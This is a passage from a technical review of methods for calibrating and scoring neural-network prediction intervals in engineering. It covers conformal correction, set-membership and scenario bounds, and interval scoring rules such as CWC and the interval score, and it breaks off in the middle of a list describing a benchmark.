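A conformal interval is built for one nominal coverage, so an engineer who needs the probability of crossing a limit may prefer to correct the network's whole predicted distribution. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed a way to do this in 2018. For each held-out reading, the engineer calculates the probability the network assigned to values at or below the observed one. If the network is calibrated, 5% of these probabilities lie below 0.05, half lie below 0.5, and so on. Isotonic regression then fits a non-decreasing curve that maps each predicted probability to the observed frequency. If only 88% of readings fall below the network's 95% quantile and 95% fall below its 99% quantile, the old 99% quantile becomes the new 95% quantile.

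Levi and colleagues use a simpler correction, variance scaling, which multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor r:

r² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / σ²(xᵢ)

If σ is 10% too small everywhere, r is about 1.11, and multiplying σ by r corrects the width, provided the errors are normal. For the exponential errors, σ already has the correct size, so r is 1 and the Gaussian interval still misses too often on the high side. Variance scaling matches the average squared error, which determines coverage only if the shape of the distribution is known.

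Isotonic regression does not assume a shape, but it treats the frequencies in the held-out sample as the true ones. This makes coverage fall short, as in the earlier example with 20 readings. A range that contains 90 of 99 held-out readings should contain only 89% of new ones. The conformal rule allows for this error at any sample size. With hundreds of readings the difference is small, so if the engineer needs the full distribution, the missing guarantee is a weak reason to avoid isotonic regression. Dewolf and colleagues mention a more practical limit, which is that isotonic regression works only with models that output a full distribution. Most directly trained networks do not output one.

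### Tests on independent data

Dewolf and colleagues compared the main families of methods with and without conformal correction. They used ten data sets of 135 to 52,397 records, on subjects from concrete strength to gas turbines, and split each at random 50 times, holding out 20% of the records for testing. Nominal coverage was 90%. They trained the uncorrected models on all the remaining data, and the corrected ones on half of it, using the other half for calibration. The table gives the lowest and highest average coverage across the data sets. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that places a normal distribution directly on the unknown function.

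| Method | Coverage before correction | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout ensemble | 30.9–96.2% | 89.7–91.3% |
| Quantile regression | 80.7–99.7% | 89.9–90.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.4–99.5% | 89.3–90.9% |
| Mean-variance network with dropout | 86.5–100% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Gaussian process, exact (eight data sets) | 78.2–92.8% | 85.9–90.2% |
| Gaussian process, approximate | 89.1–97.9% | 89.2–90.4% |

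Before correction, the dropout intervals were the furthest from the target coverage, partly because they contained no term for noise. One result does not fit the theory, since the exact Gaussian process covered only 85.9% after correction on a ship-propulsion data set. With about 4,800 calibration readings and 50 splits, chance cannot explain a shortfall of four points, so the calculation probably did not meet all the conditions of the proof.

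The results also show the spread that the beta distribution predicts. On the smallest data set, each split left 54 readings for calibration and 27 for testing. Chance variation in the two sets together should give observed coverage a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the measured value for the corrected methods was between 5.6 and 8.2 points. Coverage averaged over the splits was close to 90%, but an engineer with a single split could easily have observed 80%.

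*Two-Step MV-DeepONet* (Nie, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares two network designs for modelling physical systems. Both take a whole function as input, such as a chemical source along a line, and predict a whole field, such as the concentration at every place and time. Prob-DeepONet predicts a separate normal distribution at each point of the field. The two-step network first learns a set of patterns common to all fields and then predicts a normal distribution for the amount of each pattern.

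Before correction, both designs produced intervals that contained far too many of the test values. Across four problems, their 90% intervals contained between 98.4% and almost 100% of the values, and their 95% and 99% intervals contained more than 99%, so coverage hardly varied with the nominal level. The next table shows the effect of conformal correction on the two-step network at the 90% level.

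| Problem | Calibration runs | Coverage before | Coverage after | Reduction in mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction with diffusion | 200 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 68% |
| Burgers equation (a simple flow with shocks) | 500 | 99.1% | 90.1% | 66% |
| Flow through porous ground | 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.5% | 43% |
| Heating of a blunt body in hypersonic flow | 30 | 99.1% | 90.6% | 36% |

Here the correction removed excess width. For flow through porous ground, both designs covered close to 90% after correction, but the Prob-DeepONet intervals were about ten times as wide as the other design's. Even when conformal prediction sets the coverage, the width depends on the quality of the network.

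The results are less reassuring at the 99% level, where the corrected two-step intervals for porous flow missed 1.8% of values instead of 1%. In the hypersonic problem, 30 calibration runs are too few for a 99% guarantee, since k would be 31. The correction there made the intervals 12% wider on average, but coverage fell from 100% to 99.1%. Multiplying every width by the same factor could not have done both, so the correction must have widened some intervals and narrowed others.

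Nie and colleagues also pool the points from all the fields to calculate coverage. The hypersonic test has 13,056 points on the body's surface but only 24 runs, and errors within a run tend to be correlated. Pooled coverage of 90% is therefore possible even if, in a few runs, the values at most of the surface points fall outside their intervals.

### What the correction costs

Readings held out for calibration can't be used for training, which can widen the intervals. In Dewolf and colleagues' results for a simulated robot arm with 32 inputs, quantile regression trained on all the data covered 90.8%, while the corrected version, trained on half, covered 89.9% with intervals 26% wider. An equal split often holds out more data than calibration needs. When Dewolf and colleagues kept three quarters of the data for training, the intervals became 7% narrower on average and coverage barely changed.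 Romano and colleagues obtained narrower intervals with the correction, so it can also make up for the lost training data. It is most likely to do so when the original intervals are far from calibrated, and least likely when the record is short and the network was nearly calibrated already.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage, which is a more serious limitation for safety. In the earlier heat exchanger example, the 90% intervals covered 99% of readings at low flow and 81% at high flow. Average coverage was already 90%, so with a large calibration set q would be close to zero and the correction would barely change coverage in either regime. The engineer can instead calibrate each regime separately, which Angelopoulos and Bates call group-balanced conformal prediction. The same proof then applies within each regime, but each needs its own calibration set, and the method cannot extend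 to every operating condition without further assumptions.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition for plant data to meet. Dewolf and colleagues did not use past outputs as model inputs because data of that kind generally violate it. Shuffling one long record before splitting it makes the calibration readings exchangeable with other readings from the same record, but not with next week's readings. Statisticians have developed conformal methods for dependent data, with weaker or different guarantees.

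Nie and colleagues avoided time dependence by treating each simulated run as one unit and drawing the runs independently. An engineer who can repeat an experiment many times from fresh starting conditions could do the same. The calibration runs must still resemble the system's later runs. In the reaction problem, the two-step network's average error was 0.6% for sources as smooth as those in training and 12% for much rougher ones. Intervals calibrated on the smooth sources would be far too narrow for the rough ones, however many calibration runs the engineer used.

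## Guaranteed bounds from set-membership and scenario methods

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage averaged over operating conditions. At one reading per second, even 99.9% coverage leaves about 86 readings a day outside the interval. Many control engineers would rather have a safety bound that contains every outcome compatible with stated limits on the disturbances, at every operating condition.

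The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) explains that noisy data often don't reveal the true system, but an engineer can use set-membership identification to find the set of all systems that could have produced the data under assumed limits. If those limits are right, the true system belongs to that set, so anything that holds for every member also holds for the true system. *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (2020) stresses that this method measures a model's quality without any probabilistic assumptions.

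### The tightest band from two readings

The engineer makes two assumptions. Each reading yᵢ differs from the true value f(xᵢ) by at most e, and f changes by at most L per unit of input (L is called the Lipschitz constant). Every reading then limits what f can be at a new input x, and the band keeps the strictest of these limits:

upper(x) = smallest over i of [ yᵢ + e + L |x − xᵢ| ]

lower(x) = largest over i of [ yᵢ − e − L |x − xᵢ| ]

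Suppose the heat exchanger's outlet temperature was measured as 66.0 °C at a flow of 2 litres per minute and 62.0 °C at 4 litres per minute. The sensor is accurate to ±0.5 °C, and the temperature changes by at most 3 °C for each change of 1 litre per minute in flow. At 3 litres per minute, the first reading allows temperatures from 62.5 to 69.5 °C and the second from 58.5 to 65.5 °C. The true temperature must lie in both ranges, so it is between 62.5 and 65.5 °C. With sensor noise included, the prediction interval for the next reading is 62.0 to 66.0 °C.

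Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, prove that bounds of this form are the tightest that the data and the two limits allow. The guarantee doesn't require independent errors. It still holds if a sensor reads 0.4 °C too high all week, because that error is within the limit.

For a dynamical system, x contains the recent inputs and outputs, and |x − xᵢ| is a distance between two such lists. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, report that control engineers have used these bounds in several safety-critical controllers. In simulation mode, the previous output is known only to lie within a band, and the width of that band adds to the width of the next. For linear systems, *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* derives an error bound that holds however long the simulation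 runs. This bound depends partly on how quickly the system's response dies away.

### Limits that data can refute but not confirm

If the noise limit is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. If both readings in the example were 1.2 °C too low, the true temperature at 3 litres could be as high as 66.2 °C, above the guaranteed bound of 65.5 °C, and no one could detect the error from the two readings alone.

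Data can sometimes show that a limit is too small. If a second reading at 2 litres shows 67.4 °C, the two readings differ by 1.4 °C, which is impossible if both are within 0.5 °C of the same temperature. The limit must be at least 0.7 °C, but even that may be too small, since the next reading could be 3 °C off. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) states that one can only check whether the data invalidate the assumptions. Engineers in this field call assumptions "validated" when at least one function fits both the assumptions and the data, which means only that the data have not refuted the assumptions.

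Engineers often estimate the limits from the same data. Novara and colleagues take the smallest noise limit consistent with the readings and multiply it by a safety factor slightly above 1. *Control of nonlinear systems* estimates L in much the same way. With the original two readings, the smallest possible L is 1.5 °C per litre per minute. An engineer who chose 1.6 would get a band from 63.9 to 64.1 °C at 3 litres per minute, which is only 0.2 °C wide despite being based on two readings. Estimated limits therefore give no guarantee, and they are least reliable when data are scarce.

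Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so no finite limit on the errors is certain to hold. In one of their examples, Novara and colleagues add such noise to 100 points of a sine curve. There is a 24% chance that at least one of 100 such errors exceeds three standard deviations.

A generous noise limit is safer but permanently widens the band. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with noise of up to 0.5 and an assumed limit of 0.7, so their band can never be narrower than 0.4, however many readings are collected. With the correct limit, the band shrinks to the true function, but slowly if there are many inputs. For noise spread evenly up to its limit, their guaranteed rate implies that halving the width takes about four times as many readings with one input and 64 times as many with five (ignoring a logarithmic factor).

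Novara and colleagues narrow the band by first fitting a model and then applying the two limits to its errors. Suppose a network predicts 65.8, 64.2 and 62.1 °C at 2, 3 and 4 litres per minute, and its errors at the two readings, taken at 2 and 4 litres per minute, are +0.2 and −0.1 °C. If the network's error changes by at most 0.5 °C per litre per minute, the band at 3 litres per minute runs from 63.4 to 65.1 °C, which is 1.7 °C wide instead of 3.0. An engineer may know from physics how fast the water temperature can change, but can learn little from it about how fast a network's error can change.

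### Interval predictor models

If nobody can defend a noise limit, the engineer can instead choose the narrowest band that contains all N observations and calculate how often it will miss a new one. Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval Predictor Models*, developed this approach. A common version, which Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, set out, requires for every observation that

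|y − aᵀψ(x)| ≤ r ‖ψ(x)‖ + h

Here ψ(x) is a list of fixed features of the input, such as powers of the flow, and ‖ψ(x)‖ is its length as a vector. The band is centred on aᵀψ(x), and its half-width is the right-hand side. The engineer chooses a, r and h to minimise a weighted sum of r and h. With eight features, a has eight entries, which together with r and h makes d = 10 free parameters.

For independent observations from one unchanging distribution, the expected miss rate is at most

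d / (N + 1)

When the narrowest band containing N observations is found by solving a convex problem with d free parameters and a single best solution, the chance that a new observation falls outside the band is at most d/(N + 1). With d = 10 and N = 999, this is 1%. Convex here means that the average of two acceptable sets of parameters is also acceptable. The proof resembles the one for conformal prediction and starts with the narrowest band around all N + 1 observations, including the new one. In such a problem, there are at most d observations whose individual removal would change the band. If one observation is removed and the band is refitted, that observation can fall outside the new band only if it was one of those d. The new observation is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, which gives the bound.

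For a band with constant bounds, d = 2, so the next reading should fall outside the full range of the previous 20 with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%.

A single data set can be unlucky, so engineers also want a limit that holds with high confidence. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, provides one. As *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) states it,

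P{ miss rate > ε } ≤ Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

For d = 10, N = 999 and ε = 2%, the right-hand side is 0.5%, so at most one data set in 200 would produce a band that misses more than 2% of new observations. Campi and colleagues emphasise that this guarantee is available before anyone collects the data and requires no further assumptions about how the data are generated. But unlike a set-membership bound, it covers only the average over operating conditions.

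### Why neural networks do not fit the theory

Training all the weights of a network destroys convexity. Take a network with two hidden units,

g(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x)

The network computes the same function with w = (1, −1) and v = (2, 1) as with w = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 2), because the two units have swapped places. Averaging the two sets of weights gives w = (0, 0), which makes the output zero for every input. The average may therefore fit almost none of the data even when both original sets of weights fit all of it.

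*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) lists the consequences: there may be no useful limit on how many observations determine the solution, several different sets of observations may determine it equally well, and finding the best solution is computationally intractable. Even if the formula d/(N + 1) applied, it would give 10 for a network with d = 10,000 weights and N = 999 readings, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

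Later work by Campi, Garatti and co-authors replaces d with a number that the engineer counts after training. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, call this the wait-and-judge philosophy. The complexity s is the size of the smallest set of observations from which the same procedure would reach the same solution. It includes every observation that the band misses. For N observations and a risk β that the guarantee fails, the limit on the miss rate is ε(s) = 1 − t, where t solves

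(β/N) Σ (i choose s) t^(i − s) = (N choose s) t^(N − s), summed from i = s to N − 1

For N = 999 and β = 0.5%, this gives:

| Complexity s | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 8.0% |

At s = 10 the limit is 2.6%, a little higher than the 2% for a convex problem with d = 10, but it doesn't depend on the number of weights. Increasing the confidence by reducing β to one in a million raises the limit only to just under 4%.

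The toolbox of Wooding and colleagues solves convex problems, but scenario theory applies much more broadly. Some of the theory's results require that only one set of observations can determine the solution. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) describes this condition as mild for convex problems but restrictive in general, though some results hold without it.

In ordinary network training with a squared-error loss, every reading influences the final weights, so the complexity is usually N and the limit on the miss rate is 100%. A useful guarantee requires training whose result depends on only a few readings. Minimising the largest error is one candidate, and Lützow and colleagues say other researchers have used it to put bounds around networks.

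Lützow and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the optimisation convex. They start from a network that is already trained, ideally on other data, and add uncertain quantities to its outputs and to some of its weights. Each quantity j can vary between −αⱼ and αⱼ. After linearisation, a network with one output has the band

f(x) ± Σ αⱼ |Dⱼ(x)|

where Dⱼ(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to quantity j. Since the band is linear in the αⱼ, a linear program can find the smallest ones that enclose the data, and d is simply the number of αⱼ. The design resembles an interval neural network, but it doesn't need interval arithmetic, and the engineer can keep d small. Lützow and colleagues warn that too many uncertain quantities reduce coverage through overfitting, as the formula d/(N + 1) would suggest. In their experiments, the method gave smaller prediction sets than interval predictor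 models and standard conformal methods, at similar coverage.

### Wide bands, outliers and the price of discarding

Critics of these methods object first that the intervals are too wide. If a model's errors are normally distributed, the largest of 999 errors typically has a magnitude of about 3.4 standard deviations, so a constant-width band that contains them all is about twice as wide as a 90% interval.

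Outliers make this worse, because the most extreme observation sets the width. In the invented record of ten outlet temperatures, a constant-width band around the interval midpoints needs a half-width of 1.9 °C to contain every reading. If a faulty sensor had shown 72.0 °C at reading 7, the band would need a half-width of 5.4 °C.

Defenders reply that the engineer may discard observations, as long as the guarantee pays for it. If the engineer removes k observations and refits the band, the scenario bound becomes

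P{ miss rate > ε } ≤ (k + d − 1 choose k) Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k + d − 1

The factor in front accounts for choosing which observations to drop after seeing them. With d = 10 and N = 999, discarding ten observations raises the limit on the miss rate from 2% to about 5.3%, at the same risk of 0.5%. But if the errors are normal, it also reduces the half-width of a constant-width band from about 3.4 to 2.6 standard deviations.

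Wooding and colleagues also describe a more efficient alternative to removing observations, in which the engineer lets some fall outside the band and penalizes each miss according to its size. If ten observations fall outside the band and another ten determine its boundaries, the complexity is 20 and the limit is 4.1%.

The formula for the expected miss rate copes less well with discarding. In the version that Lützow and colleagues give, the limit is

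(k + d − 1 choose k) (k + d) / (N + 1)

For d = 10 free parameters and N = 999 scenarios, the bound rises from 1% to 11% after one discard and to 66% after two. With a single free parameter, it is only (k + 1)/(N + 1) after k discards. Lützow and colleagues point out that split conformal prediction is this single-parameter case. Choosing the 90th smallest of 99 calibration errors amounts to discarding the nine largest.

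Discarding observations does not remove the requirement that they be independent. At one reading per second, 999 consecutive readings cover less than 17 minutes, and neighbouring readings are nearly identical. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes a common alternative in control, which treats a disturbance's whole trajectory over the planning horizon as one observation. But N then counts independent runs, and few plants can supply 999 of them.

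### A middle way based on dissimilarity

Carnerero, Ramirez and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic interval predictor based on dissimilarity functions*, give up the guarantee to get narrower intervals. Like set-membership methods, their method compares the current situation directly with stored measurements of a dynamical system, without training a network. But its intervals have a nominal coverage, and it needs no bound on the noise.

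Each stored point zᵢ combines an output with the past inputs and outputs that preceded it. To judge a candidate for the next output, the method joins it to the current past values and writes the resulting point z as a weighted sum of the stored points. The dissimilarity is

J(z) = smallest value of Σ λᵢ² + γ Σ |λᵢ|, with Σ λᵢ zᵢ = z and Σ λᵢ = 1

J is small for a candidate in the middle of similar data because the weight can be spread evenly over many points. With stored temperatures of 62, 64 and 66 °C, no past values and γ = 0, a candidate of 64 °C has weights of 1/3 each and J = 0.33. A candidate of 67 °C has weights of −0.42, 0.33 and 1.08, and J = 1.46. Since the weights must add up to 1, the γ term adds an extra penalty only if some are negative, which is always the case for a candidate outside the range of the data.

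The method then gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(−bJ), and the 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. In the example with b = 1.5, 67 °C is 0.19 times as probable as 64 °C. The distribution is normal when γ = 0 and b is half the number of stored points. A larger b narrows the intervals, so for each γ, Carnerero and colleagues choose the largest b for which less than 5% of a validation set falls outside the interval on either side. They then pick the γ with the highest likelihood.

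The method was tested on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables. The task was to predict one variable a step ahead from its last two values. Nominal coverage was 90%, and the validation and test sets had 1,000 points each.

| Stored points | Dissimilarity: coverage, width | Set membership: coverage, width | Quantile regression: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91.4%, 2.06 | 89.6%, 2.94 | 82.9%, 3.10 |
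| 350 | 89.9%, 1.94 | 91.0%, 2.48 | 82.6%, 3.06 |
| 500 | 90.7%, 2.02 | 91.2%, 2.57 | 84.1%, 3.25 |

On average, the new intervals were 24% narrower than the set-membership ones at about the same coverage. Carnerero and colleagues had tuned the set-membership limits to contain 90% of the validation points, so those intervals had also lost their guarantee. The comparison with quantile regression is less informative because the regression model was linear and the Lorenz system is strongly nonlinear.

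Carnerero and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can fall below the target with any of the three methods, and suggest correcting this with a separate probabilistic validation step. Their method is also slow. For every prediction in this test, it solved a small optimisation problem for each of about 10,000 candidate outputs.

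## Which score should rank prediction intervals

In the Lorenz test, the dissimilarity intervals were narrower than the set-membership ones at about the same coverage, so the two methods were easy to rank. More often, one method covers more observations and another has narrower intervals. Engineers then combine coverage and width into one score, and the ranking can depend on which score they choose.

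### The formulas

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compare 13 measures from the literature. Two of them need only the bounds. One is CWC, which equals PINAW × [ 1 + e^(−η(PICP − c)) ] below the nominal coverage and PINAW otherwise. The other is the interval score:

interval score = (U − L) + 2/(1 − c) × (distance by which y lies outside the interval)

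The interval score applies to one reading, and the engineer averages it over the record.

The invented record of ten outlet temperatures has a nominal coverage of 0.90, a PICP of 0.80 and a PINAW of 0.42. With η = 25, its CWC is 0.42 × (1 + e^2.5), or 5.5. The interval score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which a temperature falls outside it. The two misses, of 0.1 and 0.9 °C, therefore add 2 and 18 °C to the total width of 21 °C, and the mean interval score is 41/10 = 4.1 °C.

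Suppose the engineer can fix only one of the two misses by moving a bound. Fixing the small one lowers CWC to 0.42 and the interval score to 3.9 °C. Fixing the large one lowers CWC to 0.44 and the interval score to 2.4 °C. Fixing the trivial miss therefore gives a slightly better CWC, but fixing the serious one gives a much better interval score.

The other measures need more than one interval per reading. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step at the observation:

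CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz

For a normal distribution with a = (y − μ)/σ, this becomes

CRPS = σ [ a(2Φ(a) − 1) + 2φ(a) − 1/√π ]

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. (The preprint by Wibbeke and colleagues prints this formula with the sign reversed.) If the network predicts 64.1 °C with σ = 0.58 °C, a reading of 64.1 °C gives a CRPS of 0.14 °C and a reading of 65.0 °C gives 0.60 °C. CRPS is closely related to the interval score: multiplying the interval score by (1 − c)/2 and integrating over all c from 0 to 1 gives the same number.

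The coverage error averaged over m nominal levels is

(1/m) Σ | cⱼ − PICPⱼ |

If intervals with nominal levels of 50%, 80% and 90% cover 46%, 74% and 80%, the average error is 6.7 percentage points. This measure ignores width, so it can detect poor calibration but can't show which of two calibrated methods is more useful. The calibration score of Kuleshov and colleagues is similar, but squares the differences between predicted and observed probabilities.

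The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), from Levi and colleagues, checks whether the predicted variance matches the actual error. The engineer sorts the readings by predicted standard deviation, divides them into B bins and calculates

ENCE = (1/B) Σ | RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ | / RMVⱼ

where RMVⱼ is the square root of the mean predicted variance in bin j, and RMSEⱼ is the root-mean-square error there.

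| Measure | What the network must supply | Includes width? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | one interval | yes | none |
| Interval score | one interval | yes | that of the output |
| Average coverage error | intervals at several levels | no | none |
| CRPS | a full distribution | yes, through the distribution | that of the output |
| ENCE | a mean and a variance | no | none |

An interval neural network, or a network trained with LUBE or RQR, outputs a single pair of bounds. CRPS and ENCE can't score these bounds unless the engineer assumes a distribution, and direct training was meant to avoid that assumption. If the ten temperature intervals came from normal distributions centred on their midpoints, each σ would be the half-width divided by 1.645. The seven intervals that are 2.0 °C wide would then have a predicted error of 0.61 °C and an actual error of 0.76 °C. For the three wider intervals,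 the predicted error would be 0.71 °C and the actual error 0.75 °C. The relative differences are 24% and 6%, so ENCE, which is their mean, is 15%.

### The 2014 dispute over CWC

In work on electricity load, electricity prices and wind power, Khosravi and his co-authors used CWC both to train networks and to compare the finished intervals. In *Combined nonparametric prediction intervals for wind power generation*, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2013) argued that wind forecast errors follow no standard distribution, and combined the intervals of several LUBE networks. In 2014 the journal that had published this paper and a companion paper on wind farms printed two critical comments and a reply.

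Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that CWC is not proper. A score is proper if a perfect forecast gets the best expected value. Without this property, a forecaster can hedge, improving the score without improving the forecast, so comparisons of methods may be invalid.

Their proof is an example. Independent observations between 0 and 1 have the density

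g(x) = 12 (x − ½)²

so most of them lie near 0 or 1. The ideal 90% interval with equal tails runs from 0.017 to 0.983. It has the right coverage, so its CWC is its width, 0.966. Now a forecaster gives the full range from 0 to 1 in 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the rest. These intervals also cover 90%, but their mean width is only 0.9, so they have the better CWC although they contain no information. The interval score gives the opposite ranking. It is 0.98 for the ideal interval and 1.65 for the hedge, because the single points miss by 0.375 on average.

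CWC does even worse in a finite test. In almost half of all records of 1,000 readings, the ideal 90% intervals contain fewer than 900 of the readings, and the penalty then more than doubles their CWC. A forecaster who gives the full range for exactly 900 readings and a single point for the other 100 always has a PICP of 0.90, so is never penalized.

The second comment, *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2014), concerned the paper on combined intervals. Four of the comment's five authors then wrote *Optimal prediction intervals of wind power generation* (2014) with Pinson. They write that CWC cannot accurately measure the overall skill of intervals, and they instead train a network to minimise the sum of |PICP − c| and a normalised interval score. With unlimited data, the correct equal-tailed intervals minimise both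 terms, so the sum does not reward hedging, unlike CWC.

Wan and colleagues also concede that the interval score doesn't show how much coverage and width each contribute. For normal errors, a nominal 90% interval that covers 80% of outcomes has the same expected score as one that covers 96.4%, 8% above the minimum. They therefore advise checking coverage first and using the interval score to compare methods whose coverage is similar.

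Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in the two-page *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. They analysed how CWC had affected the intervals in the two papers and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. Such an analysis can show whether the published intervals were sound, but it can't refute Pinson and Tastu's example against the formula, which is a calculation anyone can repeat.

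CWC is still in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary measure, with η = 50, and *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to set the smoothness of the bounds.

### CWC's faults in numbers, and the repairs

With c = 0.90 and η = 25, the penalty factor for the zero-width intervals that LUBE training occasionally produces is 1 + e^22.5, or about six billion. CWC multiplies this factor by the interval width, so it is still 0, the best possible value.

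The score also jumps at the nominal level, here 90%. The factor is 1 when 900 of 1,000 readings fall inside their intervals, but 1 + e^0.025 = 2.03 when 899 do. A single reading that misses its interval by perhaps 0.01 °C can therefore roughly double the score.

When coverage is below the nominal level, the ranking depends on η, which the engineer chooses freely. Suppose method A has a PINAW of 0.40 and covers 86%, while method B has a PINAW of 0.60 and covers 88%. A has the lower, and therefore better, score when η = 25 (1.49 against 1.59), but B does when η = 50 (2.23 against 3.36).

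Some of this is easy to repair. *Computation of Ultra-Short-Term Prediction Intervals of the Power Prosumption* (2023) removes the jump:

CWC = PINAW × max( 1, e^(−μ(PICP − c)/(1 − c)) )

With μ = 2.5, the exponent is the same as before, and a drop from 90% to 89.9% raises the score by 2.5% instead of doubling it. Zero-width intervals still score 0. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) avoids this fault by adding a small constant, so the score is no longer zero when the width is.

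Neither repair prevents the hedge, because the uninformative intervals in Pinson and Tastu's example have the nominal coverage and a smaller mean width. Any score that is calculated only from PICP and mean width, and that improves as the width decreases, will therefore rank them first.

The problem also arises when errors are normal. Suppose the heat exchanger spends half its time at low flow, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and half at high flow, where they have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C. Intervals with 90% coverage in both regimes have a mean width of 2.47 °C. Intervals that cover 94% at low flow and 86% at high flow also average 90% coverage, but their mean width is 2.42 °C, so they have the better CWC. An engineer who selects methods by CWC will therefore tend to choose intervals that miss most often where the plant is hardest to predict. The intervals with even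 coverage have the better interval score, at 3.09 °C against 3.15 °C.

### Why the interval score leads to equal tails

The interval score avoids these problems because it scores each reading separately, adding the interval's width to a penalty for any miss. For c = 0.90, it is a fixed multiple of the summed pinball losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles, so its expected value is lowest for the interval between those quantiles, whatever the distribution. Distance outside the interval counts 20 times as much as width, so the best bounds leave 1 reading in 20 beyond each bound.

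An engineer who fears only overheating can replace the factor of 20 with separate factors for misses above and below the interval. With 100 for misses above and 11.1 for misses below, the best interval leaves 1% of the readings above it and 9% below. Such changes need care because they can also change the coverage at which the score is lowest. For example, doubling both factors from 20 to 40 would make 95% intervals optimal. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers the interval score a closer fit than CWC, but modifies it so that large misses count for more when coverage is far too low.

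Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, call a score consistent for a type of interval if the true interval of that type always has the lowest expected score. They prove that, among the consistent scores for equal-tailed intervals, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats both sides alike and doesn't depend on where the scale has its zero, so it ranks methods in the same order in °C and in kelvin.

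Many directly trained networks are optimized for the narrowest interval, which differs from the equal-tailed one when errors are skewed. For the exponential errors of the earlier examples, the expected interval score is 3.97σ for the equal-tailed 90% interval, 4.30σ for the narrowest and 4.71σ for the Gaussian. A network that has learned the narrowest interval perfectly therefore scores 8% worse than one that has learned the equal-tailed interval. The interval score is not a fair way to rank the two, because they were trained for different targets.

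Brehmer and Gneiting show that, in general, no score can identify the shortest interval, and one of their examples explains why. Suppose that in state A, 90% of the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is then [0, 1]. In state B, 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the rest between 2 and 5, so the shortest 90% interval is [0, 2]. If a plant is almost always in state A and otherwise in state B, [0, 1] covers slightly less than 90% of the readings, and the shortest 90% interval is [0, 2].

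Let D be the expected score of [0, 1] minus that of [0, 2]. If a score were right in both pure states, D would be negative in A and positive in B. In the mixture it would be

D = (1 − λ) D(A) + λ D(B)

For small enough λ this is still negative, so the score ranks [0, 1] first although [0, 2] is correct. The ranking is wrong because the shortest interval jumps as soon as λ exceeds zero, while an expected score can only change gradually.

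The general proof covers families of distributions with gaps beside the shortest interval, as in this example. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists when every value is possible, as with mixtures of normal distributions. If errors are symmetric with a single peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same, so the problem does not arise.

In some engineering problems, the interval's width is fixed in advance. The best interval is then the one with the highest probability of containing the reading, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that counting the readings that fall inside their intervals is a consistent score for it. An engineer whose controller has room for a band exactly 3 °C wide could therefore rank methods by PICP alone, provided that every interval has that width.

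### A benchmark that recommends ENCE and CWC

Wibbeke and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real data sets, including ones on concrete strength and power-grid stability, and on ten synthetic data sets without noise. They used each measure to rank the data sets from best to worst prediction.

On the real data, the measures formed two groups. The interval score, CRPS, log-likelihood, pinball loss, root-mean-square error and average predicted uncertainty mostly agreed with one another. The calibration score, average coverage error, ENCE and a binned comparison of quantiles also mostly agreed with one another. But the two groups often disagreed, and their rankings were partly reversed. For the first data set, on forest fires, the network got a highly reliable rating on the first group of measures and the worst rating of all on the second. The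 same groups appeared on the synthetic data, except that ENCE tended to disagree with most of the other measures.

Some disagreement is expected because the groups measure different things. When a data set has noisy outputs, correct intervals must be wide, so even perfect intervals get a poor interval score, although their coverage error can be zero. Ranking data sets is therefore a harsh test of agreement. An engineer needs to rank several methods on one data set, where the noise is the same for all of them.

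Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to each real data set and counted changes of more than 3% in each measure. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved and another worsened. They warn that researchers could present almost any method as a success by choosing the measure afterwards. This warning is well supported and applies equally to interval methods.

To find out which measures are right, they then simulated predictions whose errors match the stated uncertainty, and spoiled them in four ways:

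- They multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors running from 0.9 to 1.1.
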